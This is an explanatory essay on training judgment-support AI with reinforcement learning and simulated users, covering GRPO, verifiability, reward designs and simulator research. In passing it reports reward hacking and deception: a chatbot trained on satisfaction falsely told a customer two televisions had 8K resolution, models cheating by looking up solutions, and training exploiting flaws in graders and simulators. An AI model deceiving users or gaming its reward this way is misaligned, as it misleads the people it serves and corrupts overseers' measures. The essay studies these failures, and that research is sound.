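# Can user simulation make judgment-support tools as trainable as autonomous agents?

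## Why checkable tasks are easy to train on and advice is not

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to continue text that people have written. Developers later train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the grading. It is much harder to apply to AI that advises people, because the value of advice depends on what somebody does with it. One proposed remedy is user simulation, in which a second model plays the person, or predicts how the person would respond to the advice, and developers compute the score from that response. Whether such a score could make advisory AI as trainable as AI that works alone depends first on what makes any task trainable.

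### How reinforcement learning works

Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* contrasts reinforcement learning with ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict text by imitating the patterns already in it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and a grader scores the attempt. Engineers call one complete attempt or conversation a rollout. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a second language model that checks the answer against a list of criteria. A score from an automatic check, such as a passed test or a matching answer, is called a verifiable reward.

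Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used version of the method and a simple one to follow. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts, and the grader gives each a score r. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" A for every rollout i, by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

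A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight rollouts on a mathematics problem reach the right answer. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the correct rollouts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. To keep training stable, GRPO caps how much any rollout can gain from a single update and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second network would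 need.

The model learns from differences between rollouts in a group, so if all eight fail, or all eight succeed, it learns nothing from that question. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time. In *DeepSeekMath*, training made the model's most common answer right more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. At least in that experiment, training mostly made the model more consistent at what it could already sometimes do. To be trained this way on advice, a model must already give good advice sometimes, and the grader must be able to tell when it has.

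Mathematics and code meet these conditions easily. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by matching its final answers to mathematics problems, given in a fixed format, against the known answers, and by running its code against prepared test cases. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Computing cost $202,000, or roughly four cents per rollout including the updates to the model. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

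The researchers excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine, and said that a dependable score for writing is hard to construct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that mathematics and code have definite right answers, so one yes-or-no score at the end carries enough information even after a long chain of reasoning, but that it may not for subjective tasks.

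### One bug, two kinds of system

An autonomous agent carries out a task itself, and the result determines the agent's score. A judgment-support tool produces output that informs a person's decision.

Suppose a payment page sometimes charges customers twice, and an agent is given the bug report, the source code and a set of failing tests. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs the tests. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included about 8,000 problems of this kind, drawn from real bug reports on GitHub. Now suppose the fix is already written, and an engineer must decide whether to ship it on the evening before a holiday weekend. A judgment-support tool reviews the change, lists the parts with little test coverage, estimates how likely problems are and suggests what to check first. The engineer then ships or waits, and may ignore the advice. The advice was good if it led to a better decision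 than the engineer would have made without it, which a test suite can't measure.

Meta's *The state of the research* describes one such tool, the company's Diff Risk Score, a model that predicts whether a code change will cause a serious incident in the live product. One use is to let some changes through during sensitive periods such as holiday shopping week, when teams used to freeze their code altogether. Meta can check the accuracy of these predictions against past records, but their helpfulness also depends on the reviewers. Nagappan and Rigby studied helpfulness at Meta by asking whether interventions aimed at high-risk changes improve code review without slowing developers down.

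The same formal theory can describe both autonomous agents and judgment-support tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older training, in which the model gives one response and receives one score, with the training of agents that act over many steps. The agent's objective is the expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t), where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The situation can include messages from a user as readily as the output of a program, but it is hard to find an R for the moment when the user decides.

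### Five properties of a trainable task

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that reinforcement learning needs tasks the model can practice. Developers must be able to restart the task, run it many times and score each attempt automatically. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this training: people agree on what a good solution is, solutions can be checked quickly, many can be checked at once, the score tracks quality with little noise, and the score ranks solutions by degree. From these Wei derives a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

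Both lists suit puzzles and programs better than advice. Wei treats a noisy score and a score that tracks the wrong thing as one fault, but advice can have the second without the first. Users might rate a flattering answer highly every time, which would make the rating consistent but misleading. Neither list covers what happens when the model begins to exploit weaknesses in the grader. A more useful breakdown for comparing agents with advisers has five properties: cost per attempt, delay before the score, noise, resistance to gaming, and closeness of the score to the real aim.

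| Property | Agent that fixes the bug | Tool that advises on shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Computing only: cents, or a dollar or two on long tasks | Computing plus an engineer's time |
| Delay before the score | Usually seconds to minutes | Minutes for the engineer's opinion of the advice, weeks or months for the consequences |
| Noise | Low: the same fix nearly always gets the same test result | High: the result also depends on the engineer, the week's traffic and luck |
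| Resistance to gaming | Moderate: tests have holes, but developers can find and close many of them | Low for the engineer's opinion, higher for consequences |
| Closeness to the real aim | Fair: passing tests usually means the bug is gone, though the code may be clumsy | Poor for the engineer's opinion, good for consequences when anyone can observe them |

Checkable tasks have problems too. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, though some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Several interviewees also worried that models cheat, for instance by looking up the solution. Checking can also be slow. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation took too long. DeepSeek proposed running the checks in parallel with training, and that kind of engineering can handle a delay of minutes or hours.

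Advice is harder to train on because its two candidate scores have opposite faults. The first score is whether people, or a language model acting as judge, think the advice seems good. It is quick and cheap to collect, but developers can train on it only for a short while. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers trained a reward model for general helpfulness, a network that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer, on 66,000 pairs of answers. When they optimized against it, the reward kept climbing while performance on competitive programming fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

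Scoring the tool by the consequences of the decision is more faithful, but those consequences are noisy as well as delayed. Suppose a better version of the tool raises the share of shipping decisions that turn out well from 70% to 75%. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 1,250 decisions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold. Reinforcement learning averages over many weak signals, so it does not have to settle every comparison, but it needs many more signals when each is this weak. And if the engineer holds the change back, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

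Human users pose a further difficulty for GRPO, which compares several rollouts on the same question. Developers can restore a code repository to its starting state eight times, but an engineer who has heard one piece of advice will still remember it when hearing the next. Giving each version to a different engineer would mix differences among the engineers with differences in the advice. A simulated user starts afresh every time, which may be as strong an attraction as its low price.

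### What half a million conversations cost

Most arguments for simulation nonetheless begin with price, and a worked example shows how much of the difficulty price explains. Suppose a fairly modest training run has 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 512,000 conversations. Suppose also that each conversation takes a person 10 minutes, that the person earns $15 an hour, and that simulating the person's side of a conversation costs one cent.

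| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| Human time | about 85,000 hours | none |
| Cost | $1.28 million | about $5,000 |

Simulation is 250 times cheaper on these assumptions. If long conversations or a large simulator model raise the one-cent cost to ten cents, simulation costs about $51,000 in total and is still 25 times cheaper.

Still, a large AI company could afford $1.28 million. One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts for training tasks and environments often reach seven figures per quarter. The schedule is also feasible. With 512 people working at once, each step takes ten minutes and the whole run takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Agent rollouts can also be expensive. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, gives an average of around 100,000 tokens (word fragments)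 for a rollout on an advanced task. At the price it quotes for the model Grok 4, $15 per million tokens, each rollout costs $1.50, compared with $2.50 for the ten minutes of human time.

Hiring people becomes unaffordable when the run grows or the decision requires expertise. At R1-Zero's scale of 5.3 million rollouts, the same workers at $15 an hour would cost about $13 million, some 66 times what DeepSeek spent on computing. If the task needs someone like the engineer in the shipping example, at $150 an hour, even the small run costs $12.8 million. Developers rarely get a training run right the first time, so they would usually have to pay for more than one.

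Delay is harder to overcome with money. Each training step uses rollouts from the model produced by the previous steps, so the steps have to happen in order. If the result of a decision appears after a year, a run of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 years, whatever the budget. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anybody can propose in a moment but which would take years to test. A developer could instead store a year's worth of advice with its outcomes and train on that, but the advice would have come from last year's model. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers from the starting model with training on correct answers from the current one. The two did about equally well at first, but the current model's answers later gave a clear advantage. That experiment used mathematics problems, which can be scored immediately, and the gap seems unlikely to be smaller for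 advice.

So saving money is a moderate reason to simulate users, and saving time is a much stronger one. A simulator that supplies cheap conversations but doesn't forecast how the decision turns out would leave the time problem unsolved. The proposal to score advice by simulated uptake, meaning a model's prediction of what the person will do with it, would solve part of that problem.

### Whether training leans toward autonomy

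If checkable tasks are easy to train on and advice is not, developers may improve agents faster than advisers for reasons that have little to do with which is more useful. This is a hypothesis, and the most direct evidence for it comes from a team at Amazon's cloud division. Amazon Science's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* says the team focused on agents that complete tasks on their own, with results it could verify against known answers, and that this "reduces our dependency on simulated users". On AppWorld, a set of everyday chores that an agent performs through phone apps, training on only 72 examples raised a mid-sized open model's completion rate from 39% to 72%.

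That is a plain statement of the motive from people who had it, but they are one research team describing what they call simplifying assumptions for an experiment, which is far from a company's strategy. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) gives a broader account from outside the large labs. Researchers have so far applied reinforcement learning to domains that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and code, and it remains unclear how to extend it to tutoring or other work with people. Lin and Tomlin add that some of the hardest problems are hard to define rather than hard to solve, and so require more interaction with people. If they are right, the lean toward checkable tasks would do the most harm on problems where people most need help with judgment.

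DeepSeek's choices show a preference for checkable tasks, but they are weaker evidence of a preference for autonomy than they first appear. The roughly 80,000 reasoning problems behind R1 were checkable by design. Most were exam-style questions, though, and a model that answers an exam question is neither acting for anyone nor advising anyone. Inferring a preference for autonomy also requires showing that removing the person is usually the easiest way to make a practical task checkable. The Amazon account supports that claim directly, and the shipping example makes it plausible.

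R1's intermediate versions provide mild evidence that skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to advice. If it did, the difficulty of training on advice directly would not matter. The first stage of reinforcement learning, which relied on checkable problems, raised accuracy on the mathematics competition from 59% to 74%. On two benchmarks where a language model judges general helpfulness, one score rose from 50 to 56 and the other fell from 77 to 73. They reached 88 and 92 only after later stages added general-purpose examples and preference-based rewards. The evidence is mild because it comes from a single model from early 2025, and a judge's preference is a poor measure of whether advice improves a decision.

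Customer demand is the main rival explanation. People will pay to have an expense report filed, and perhaps less for help thinking about one. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now sells agent training as a product, which it announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026). It says customers can match the accuracy of large models on their own tasks with smaller, cheaper ones, and it presumably expects buyers. Publicity may also play a part. Wei observes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade are easy to check, so a lab that wants to top the rankings has a reason to work on checkable tasks even if it could train on others.

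The interviews do not separate these explanations. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs look very heavily at "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office workflows such as updating customer records are perfect on both counts. If tasks usually have both qualities or neither, it is impossible to tell from labs' purchases which quality drove them. Interviewees also reported growing interest in training on multi-turn conversations with users. This is evidence against any strong version of the hypothesis, since a lab that cared only about easy scoring would have no reason to include users in training.

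## What simulated uptake means and how it becomes a reward

To train a judgment-support tool on people's decisions, developers need a number for how much better each decision was than the one the person would have made without the tool's advice. Neither decision is easy to predict, and the same advice can help a lot or do harm depending on how the person responds.

### The value of a piece of advice

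Let x be the case, such as the fix to the payment page and the circumstances around it, and let m be the tool's message. The engineer then takes an action a, such as shipping or waiting. Engineers differ, and one engineer may choose differently on different days, so the response is a set of probabilities, P(a | x, m), one for each action. An outcome score u(x, a) measures how well each action turns out in that case, averaged over luck. The value of the advice is

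V(x, m) = Σ_a P(a | x, m) u(x, a) − Σ_a P(a | x, ∅) u(x, a)

where ∅ stands for no advice. Each sum runs over the possible actions and gives the expected quality of the decision. Suppose shipping tonight has an outcome score of 0.2 and waiting has a score of 0.8. An engineer who would have shipped with probability 0.6 has an expected score of 0.44. If a warning from the tool lowers that probability to 0.3, the expected score rises to 0.62, so the warning is worth 0.18.

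Simulated uptake replaces P, which nobody knows in advance, with a model's estimate and leaves the outcome score unchanged. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this method. It starts from the expected score over people's actions, then replaces the people with a model fitted to recorded human decisions.

The no-advice sum is the same for every rollout on a case, so it cancels out in training when GRPO subtracts the group's average. It still matters for deciding whether the tool is worth having and, if the tool can withhold advice, when to offer it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice that appeared every time.

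The same subtraction cancels some of the simulator's errors. If the simulator overrates people's decisions on a case by ten points for every message, training is unaffected. The harmful errors are those that differ between messages, because they can make worse advice score higher.

The formula counts only the quality of the decision, but advice also takes up people's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, consider experts who first decide alone and then hear from the tool. When the tool contradicts the expert, the expected loss is

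p × (loss if the advice stands) + (1 − p) × (loss if the expert's decision stands) + α

where p is the estimated probability that the expert accepts the advice and α is the cost of sorting out the disagreement. They estimate p from the expert's confidence and the confidence that the tool reports. Their tool keeps quiet whenever speaking would raise the expected loss.

### One tool, several kinds of user

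Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time and the tool's advice is right 85% of the time. A person who does not follow the advice falls back on their own judgment, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the advice was. Let f_right be how often the person follows right advice and f_wrong how often they follow wrong advice. Then

accuracy = 0.85 × [f_right + (1 − f_right) × 0.70] + 0.15 × (1 − f_wrong) × 0.70

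A discerning user follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time. This user is correct 97% of the time when the advice is right and 49% when it is wrong, or 89.8% overall. A contrary user, who follows right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 95% of the time, is correct only 67.7% of the time overall, which is worse than with no advice.

| User | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy | Value of the advice |
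|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 89.8% | +19.8 points |
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | +15.0 points |
| Follows at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 77.5% | +7.5 points |
| Ignores the tool | 0% | 0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Contrary | 30% | 95% | 67.7% | −2.3 points |

The formula simplifies to 0.255 × f_right − 0.105 × f_wrong, where 0.255 is the chance that the advice is right and the person alone would have been wrong, and 0.105 is the chance of the reverse. So the advice does harm only if the person follows it more than about 2.4 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right, which would be odd. A skilled person is more easily harmed. Someone who is right 90% of the time alone does worse with this tool unless they follow right advice at least about 1.6 times as often as wrong advice. An accurate response model therefore matters most when the user is about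 as good as the tool, or better.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses the standard terms over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate matter. In the example, the contrary user follows the tool about 40% of the time. Someone who followed it equally often, but regardless of whether it was right, would reach 76.0% accuracy. The separation is useful because a simulator could match how often people follow advice and still misjudge their accuracy by eight points.

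How users respond to a tool can even matter more than how accurate it is. Discerning users reach 87.4% accuracy with a tool that is right only 80% of the time, while random followers reach 77.5% with the better tool. Wolczynski and colleagues make the related point that a less accurate model can be a better adviser to an expert if it is strong where the expert is weak.

Advice can also hurt people who use it rationally. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who hears the advice, decides how much further checking is worth the effort, and then acts. The advice may make this person confident enough to stop checking, even though the checks would have led to a better final choice. They prove that advice cannot lower the expected quality of the decision when the world has only two possible states, whatever the actions and payoffs. With three states it can, as in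 one example where treatment greatly helps a severely ill patient, slightly helps a low-risk patient and harms a patient with a third condition. This measure of decision quality doesn't count the effort saved by checking less.

A reassuring review could likewise lead the engineer to skip a manual test that would have exposed the fault. A simulator that predicts only whether the engineer agrees with the review would miss this. To estimate P properly, the simulator must also model what the engineer looks up or tests between reading the review and deciding.

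### Producing behavior and scoring it

In training, a simulated user can produce the person's behavior, such as questions, replies and the final choice, and it can also score the result. Lin and Tomlin point out that the same model need not do both. For instance, a simulated user might explain what a program should do, while an ordinary test checks the finished code.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the environment's transition function in reinforcement learning. Given the conversation so far and the assistant's latest message, the user's reply determines the situation the assistant faces next. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) defines the goal of user simulation as building an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user may take on a specific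 task with a specific system. The actions simulated can range from one click to a person's habits across many tasks. Predicting whether someone will follow a recommendation is near the narrow end of that range and may not require a simulator that can hold a conversation.

The two jobs can also require different information about the same person. In a follow-up essay, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) observe that people often do not know what they want until they see it. The model that produces behavior might therefore be told only that the user slightly prefers outdoor seating, while the scoring model is given the exact value of that preference. In an earlier project, DialOp, they gave simulated users vague preferences and revealed exact scores only when the assistant made a concrete proposal. An assistant could then earn credit for helping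 users find an option they would not have asked for.

Developers have combined the two jobs in three main ways.

| Design | Who or what computes the score | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Checked outcome | An automatic check of the simulated user's decision | A model predicts whether the engineer ships, and incident records give the score for that choice |
| LLM judge | A separate language model that reads the conversation | A model plays the engineer, and a judge grades how helpful the tool was |
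| Simulated satisfaction | The simulated user | A model plays the engineer and rates the tool from 1 to 5 |

### Simulated behavior with a checked outcome

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express confidence in a way that helps readers judge its claims. Scoring readers' real decisions would have meant tracing how what they learned affected those decisions, so the researchers used trivia questions with known answers. The model writes a paragraph on the topic of a question. A simulated reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability on the right one. This reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Confident mistakes reduce the reward sharply: a paragraph that leads the reader to put 90% on the right answer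 earns −0.11, while one that leads the reader to put 10% on it earns −2.30.

The trained model gave human readers better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained for factual accuracy, with accuracy as good or better. But both human and simulated readers were instructed to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the experiment required them to rely fully on the model. The result shows that people can tell from the text how confident the model is, but not whether they would take that confidence into account when they had opinions of their own.

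Shu and colleagues estimated the response from data instead. They showed volunteers short social-media posts, half written by people and half by a language model, and asked which was which. Each post came with hints about what to look for but no verdict. The researchers used 21,263 decisions to fit a small model that predicts, from a post and its hints, the probability that a person will answer "AI". They then trained a language model to write hints, using the logarithm of the predicted probability of a correct answer as the reward.

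In a randomized test, people who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time, and people who also saw the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time. The difference of 13.6 percentage points directly measures V, averaged over cases. Much of this gain depended on using data from real people. When the researchers instead fitted the response model to the answers of a language model posing as a participant, people who saw the resulting hints were right only 55.2% of the time. With the original hints, the language model had been right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people.

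The experiment also included a model that was rewarded for classifying the posts correctly itself. It reached 85.6% accuracy, but people who read its hints were right only about 55% of the time. This is good evidence that skill at a checkable task does not automatically produce useful advice. It is weaker evidence for giving advice at all, since anyone able to copy the model's verdicts would have done better than every group of readers.

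This design verifies the outcome score but not the response model. Shu and colleagues tested their response model by having it pick which of two sets of hints for the same post had led people to more correct decisions. It scored 64.1%, with half credit for ties, and 72.4% when people's accuracy with the two sets had differed by at least 25 points. These scores probably understate the model's skill, because people's accuracy with each set was measured from only about four decisions. On hints trained against the model, however, it predicted that people would be 71.2% accurate, but their actual accuracy was 63.7%.

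The outcome score must cover every action the simulated person might take. This is easy when each post has a label, but incident records seldom include changes that engineers held back.

### Simulated behavior with an LLM judge

Many conversations have no right answer to check against. Suh and colleagues trained assistants on open-ended requests such as rewriting a text. They gave the simulated user a goal that the assistant could not see, and each side sent up to five messages. Two language models, which were given the user's goal, then graded the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Their grades could therefore reflect both whether the assistant had found out what the user wanted and whether its answers read well. The average of the two grades was the reward for GRPO.

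This extends training to almost any subject, but leaves both the simulated user and the judge unverified. The simulated user may not behave like a person, and the judge may reward the wrong things. Suh and colleagues used different models as judges for their automated evaluation, which catches the quirks of one judge but not a bias that all of them share. The reward also doesn't include u. A judge can grade a review of the payment fix as thorough and clear without establishing whether the engineer chose well afterwards. Developers could ask the judge to assess the decision itself, but that grade would be only as good as the judge's own assessment of whether to ship.

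### The simulated user's own satisfaction

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, dropped the separate judge. Before each reply, their simulated user writes a private evaluation of the assistant that includes a rating from 1 to 5, and the assistant's reward is its average rating over the conversation. This cut the computing needed for a training run by more than half, and the resulting assistants did about as well on a benchmark as those trained with a judge. However, the ratings reflect real people's opinions only indirectly, because the simulated user learned to produce them from examples in which another language model guessed, from real conversations, what the users were thinking. On conversations that people had also rated, the correlation between their ratings and the simulated ones was about 0.4.

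Even perfect ratings would leave a larger problem, because people can be satisfied and still decide badly. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, participants preferred hints trained on human preferences to untrained ones 62.2% of the time, but people who used the trained hints were right only about 54% of the time. Those preferences came from real people, so simulating people more accurately would not have solved the problem.

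*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to choose one or leave. A customer who left got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without a feature they needed got −1. Otherwise the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 got 0.8. When the researchers trained the chatbot on customers' immediate satisfaction, ratings rose while utility fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

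Liang and colleagues then showed customers a simulated outcome of the purchase before they rated the chatbot, and both satisfaction and utility rose. The chatbot could no longer gain by raising false hopes, since nothing it said would change the outcome. They argue that this holds even when the simulated outcome is inaccurate. They are right about the incentive to deceive, but an inaccurate outcome can still reward bad recommendations. The shop had a table of features to check purchases against. Without a record like that, the simulated outcome would also need to be verified.

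### Lin and Tomlin's case for simulated people

Despite these gaps, Lin and Tomlin argue that developers may have little choice but to use simulated users if models are to learn tutoring and other work with people. Training on expert demonstrations instead would mean recording many week-long jobs, which is becoming prohibitively expensive. And if models help to make discoveries at the frontier of science, there may be few human examples of how to explain those discoveries. Good tutors and salespeople learn through experience, and Lin and Tomlin want models to learn the same way, which requires a training environment with people in it.

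Researchers have already trained agents with simulated human partners in the games Overcooked, Hanabi and Minecraft, and have generally found that the results depend on the quality of the simulated partner. An agent that practices only with copies of itself learns narrow ways of cooperating with other models and does badly with people.

Language models are more humanlike partners than those earlier agents, but Lin and Tomlin warn that reinforcement learning "will put optimization pressure on any unrealistic features of the user simulator." If some strange prompt that wouldn't work on a person could make the simulated user cooperate, a large enough training run would find it. Lin and Tomlin list eight defects of simulated users and how each would affect an assistant trained with them.

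| Defect in the simulated user | Consequence for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Knows too much | Does not learn to teach people new things |
| Remembers too well | Does not learn to be brief or easy to follow |
| Is too helpful | Learns to work only with helpful users who take the initiative |
| Loses the thread of long conversations | Does not learn to adapt to a user as the conversation goes on |
| Hallucinates | Listens only selectively to what users say |
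| Lacks diversity | Learns to adapt only to typical users, or to ones who resemble language models |
| Has no consistent knowledge or beliefs | Does not learn to share useful information or win people over |
| Only acts the part, with weak goals of its own | Learns to help only in basic ways |

In their examples, a simulated beginner in linear algebra understands every explanation at once and can correct the tutor's mistakes. When every explanation succeeds, GRPO produces no learning signal. A simulated patient volunteers every symptom, so the simulated doctor never has to learn to ask about them. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable espresso machine because it won't have to own or maintain it.

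Lin and Tomlin find the easy fixes unsatisfactory. A developer can tell the simulated shopper to be persistent, but that makes the shopper stubborn without giving it reasons. Telling the simulated patient to hold back certain facts is hardly better than telling the doctor to ask more questions, which needs no simulator. A weaker model would know less, but its limitations would not be human. They expect some defects to fade as models improve, but excessive knowledge seems likely to get worse.

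The essay dates from July 2025 and rests on illustrative conversations, so it shows that these defects can occur but not how common or harmful they are. Its argument that simulation is necessary also depends on ruling out the alternatives, and Lin and Tomlin say it is unclear what those would be, apart from training with real people in the loop. In their follow-up essay, they are more open to alternatives and ask when simulation is more useful than offline data, gradual deployment or learning online from real people. The hint-writing experiment combined these approaches, since real people supplied the decisions and a model extended them to new hints.

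That experiment also supports the most hopeful suggestion in the original essay. Lin and Tomlin think simulators may not have to match human behavior fully, and "partial models" of the behaviors that matter for a particular task may be enough. The response model of Shu and colleagues produced only the probability of one of two answers, and had no conversation, memory or goals, yet the hints it helped to train improved real decisions. The task was just as narrow, though, with hints in a fixed format and no opportunity to ask questions or look things up.

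The formula for V implies that developers can leave a behavior out of a partial model if the behavior affects people's decisions equally whichever message they receive. They can probably leave out an engineer's typing style, for example. But a model for the shipping decision would have to include the engineer's habit of skipping manual tests after a reassuring review, because that habit depends on the message.

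## How simulated users are built and how assistants are trained against them

In the early 2000s, before large language models, researchers built partial models of users to train spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking flights. A component called the dialogue manager chose what the system would say next. When a caller asked for New York, the dialogue manager could ask the caller to confirm the destination, or save a turn by asking for the date of the trip to New York. Saving the turn made a misheard destination harder to correct.

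*A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) described how a dialogue manager could learn such choices. Recorded calls were too few to learn from directly and might not contain the best strategy, so researchers fitted a statistical model to them that predicted callers' responses. The manager then practiced on that model by reinforcement learning, using the simulated caller's feedback. The aim was an efficient call rather than a better choice of flight, so nobody scored the caller's decision. Researchers judged these user models directly, by how accurately they predicted real responses, and indirectly, by the quality of the strategies they produced. Developers of newer simulators still use both tests.

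### Asking a model to play the user

The easiest way to simulate a user today is to prompt a general language model to act as one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Flipping the Dialogue* with GPT-4o and several smaller models, which they told to spread a request over several messages, keep it short and make the occasional typo.

These role-playing simulators often broke character. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

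GPT-4o is a better assistant than GPT-4o-mini but was a worse simulated user in these tests. GPT-4o-mini kept to the user's role in 80% of them, twice as often as GPT-4o. Newer models still have this problem. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how well generated replies passed for a real user's. GPT-5 did little better than an untrained model with 8 billion parameters, and its replies tended to be long, heavily hedged and recognizable as an assistant's. Lin and Tomlin expected some defects of simulated users to fade as models improve, but this one seems to come from the training that makes a model a good assistant.

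### Learning from the user's side of real conversations

The alternative that Naous and colleagues proposed was to fine-tune a model, that is, to continue its training on a narrower set of examples. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries, and trained the model to produce the user's messages instead of the assistant's. For each user message u, training raises

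log P(u | intent, conversation so far)

where the intent is a short description of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote for every conversation. Getting the intent right took some care. Without one, developers cannot steer the simulator toward a task, and with a fully detailed one the simulator merely repeats it. Each conversation also supplied an example of when to stop, in the form of a marker after the assistant's last reply.

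The user simulator UserLM-8b was trained on just over a million examples drawn from about 344,000 conversations. Its training started from a base model, which is a model trained only to continue text. Starting from a model already trained as an assistant gave worse results.

UserLM-8b predicted real users' messages much better than other models did. The usual measure is perplexity, where a score of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model from outside the project.

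| Measure | GPT-4o playing the user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Keeps to the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 39% | 94% | not measured |
| Ends conversations at the right point, out of 100 | 1 | 64 | not applicable |

The choice of simulator also had a large effect on the assistant's score. On 65 programming and mathematics tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, and they may well be right, but they had no real users on these tasks to compare it with. The lower score could also have causes other than realism. Any assistant will do worse when the simulator leaves out part of the task, and UserLM-8b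 conveyed 77% of the information in the original task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b also often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

UserLM-8b produces only the user's messages. To train an assistant with it, a developer would have to add a score from an automatic check or an LLM judge. UserLM-8b was not trained on what people decided after their conversations.

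### Rewarding the opinion instead of the wording

A model that learns from a person's wording can pick up their habits but miss their point. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who often uses emojis. A fine-tuned model reproduced the emojis, but its reply to a news story left out what the person had wanted to say.

HumanLM instead learns to infer the person's belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. During training, the model sometimes writes a whole reply and sometimes only describes one of these states, such as disagreement with a policy. An LLM judge scores each description from 0 to 1 for consistency with what the person wrote, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. Separate scores let the model correct the particular state it got wrong, whereas a single score for the whole reply could be the same whether the stance or the emotion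 was wrong. The judge compares several descriptions at once because, when it scored them individually, even vague ones tended to get full marks.

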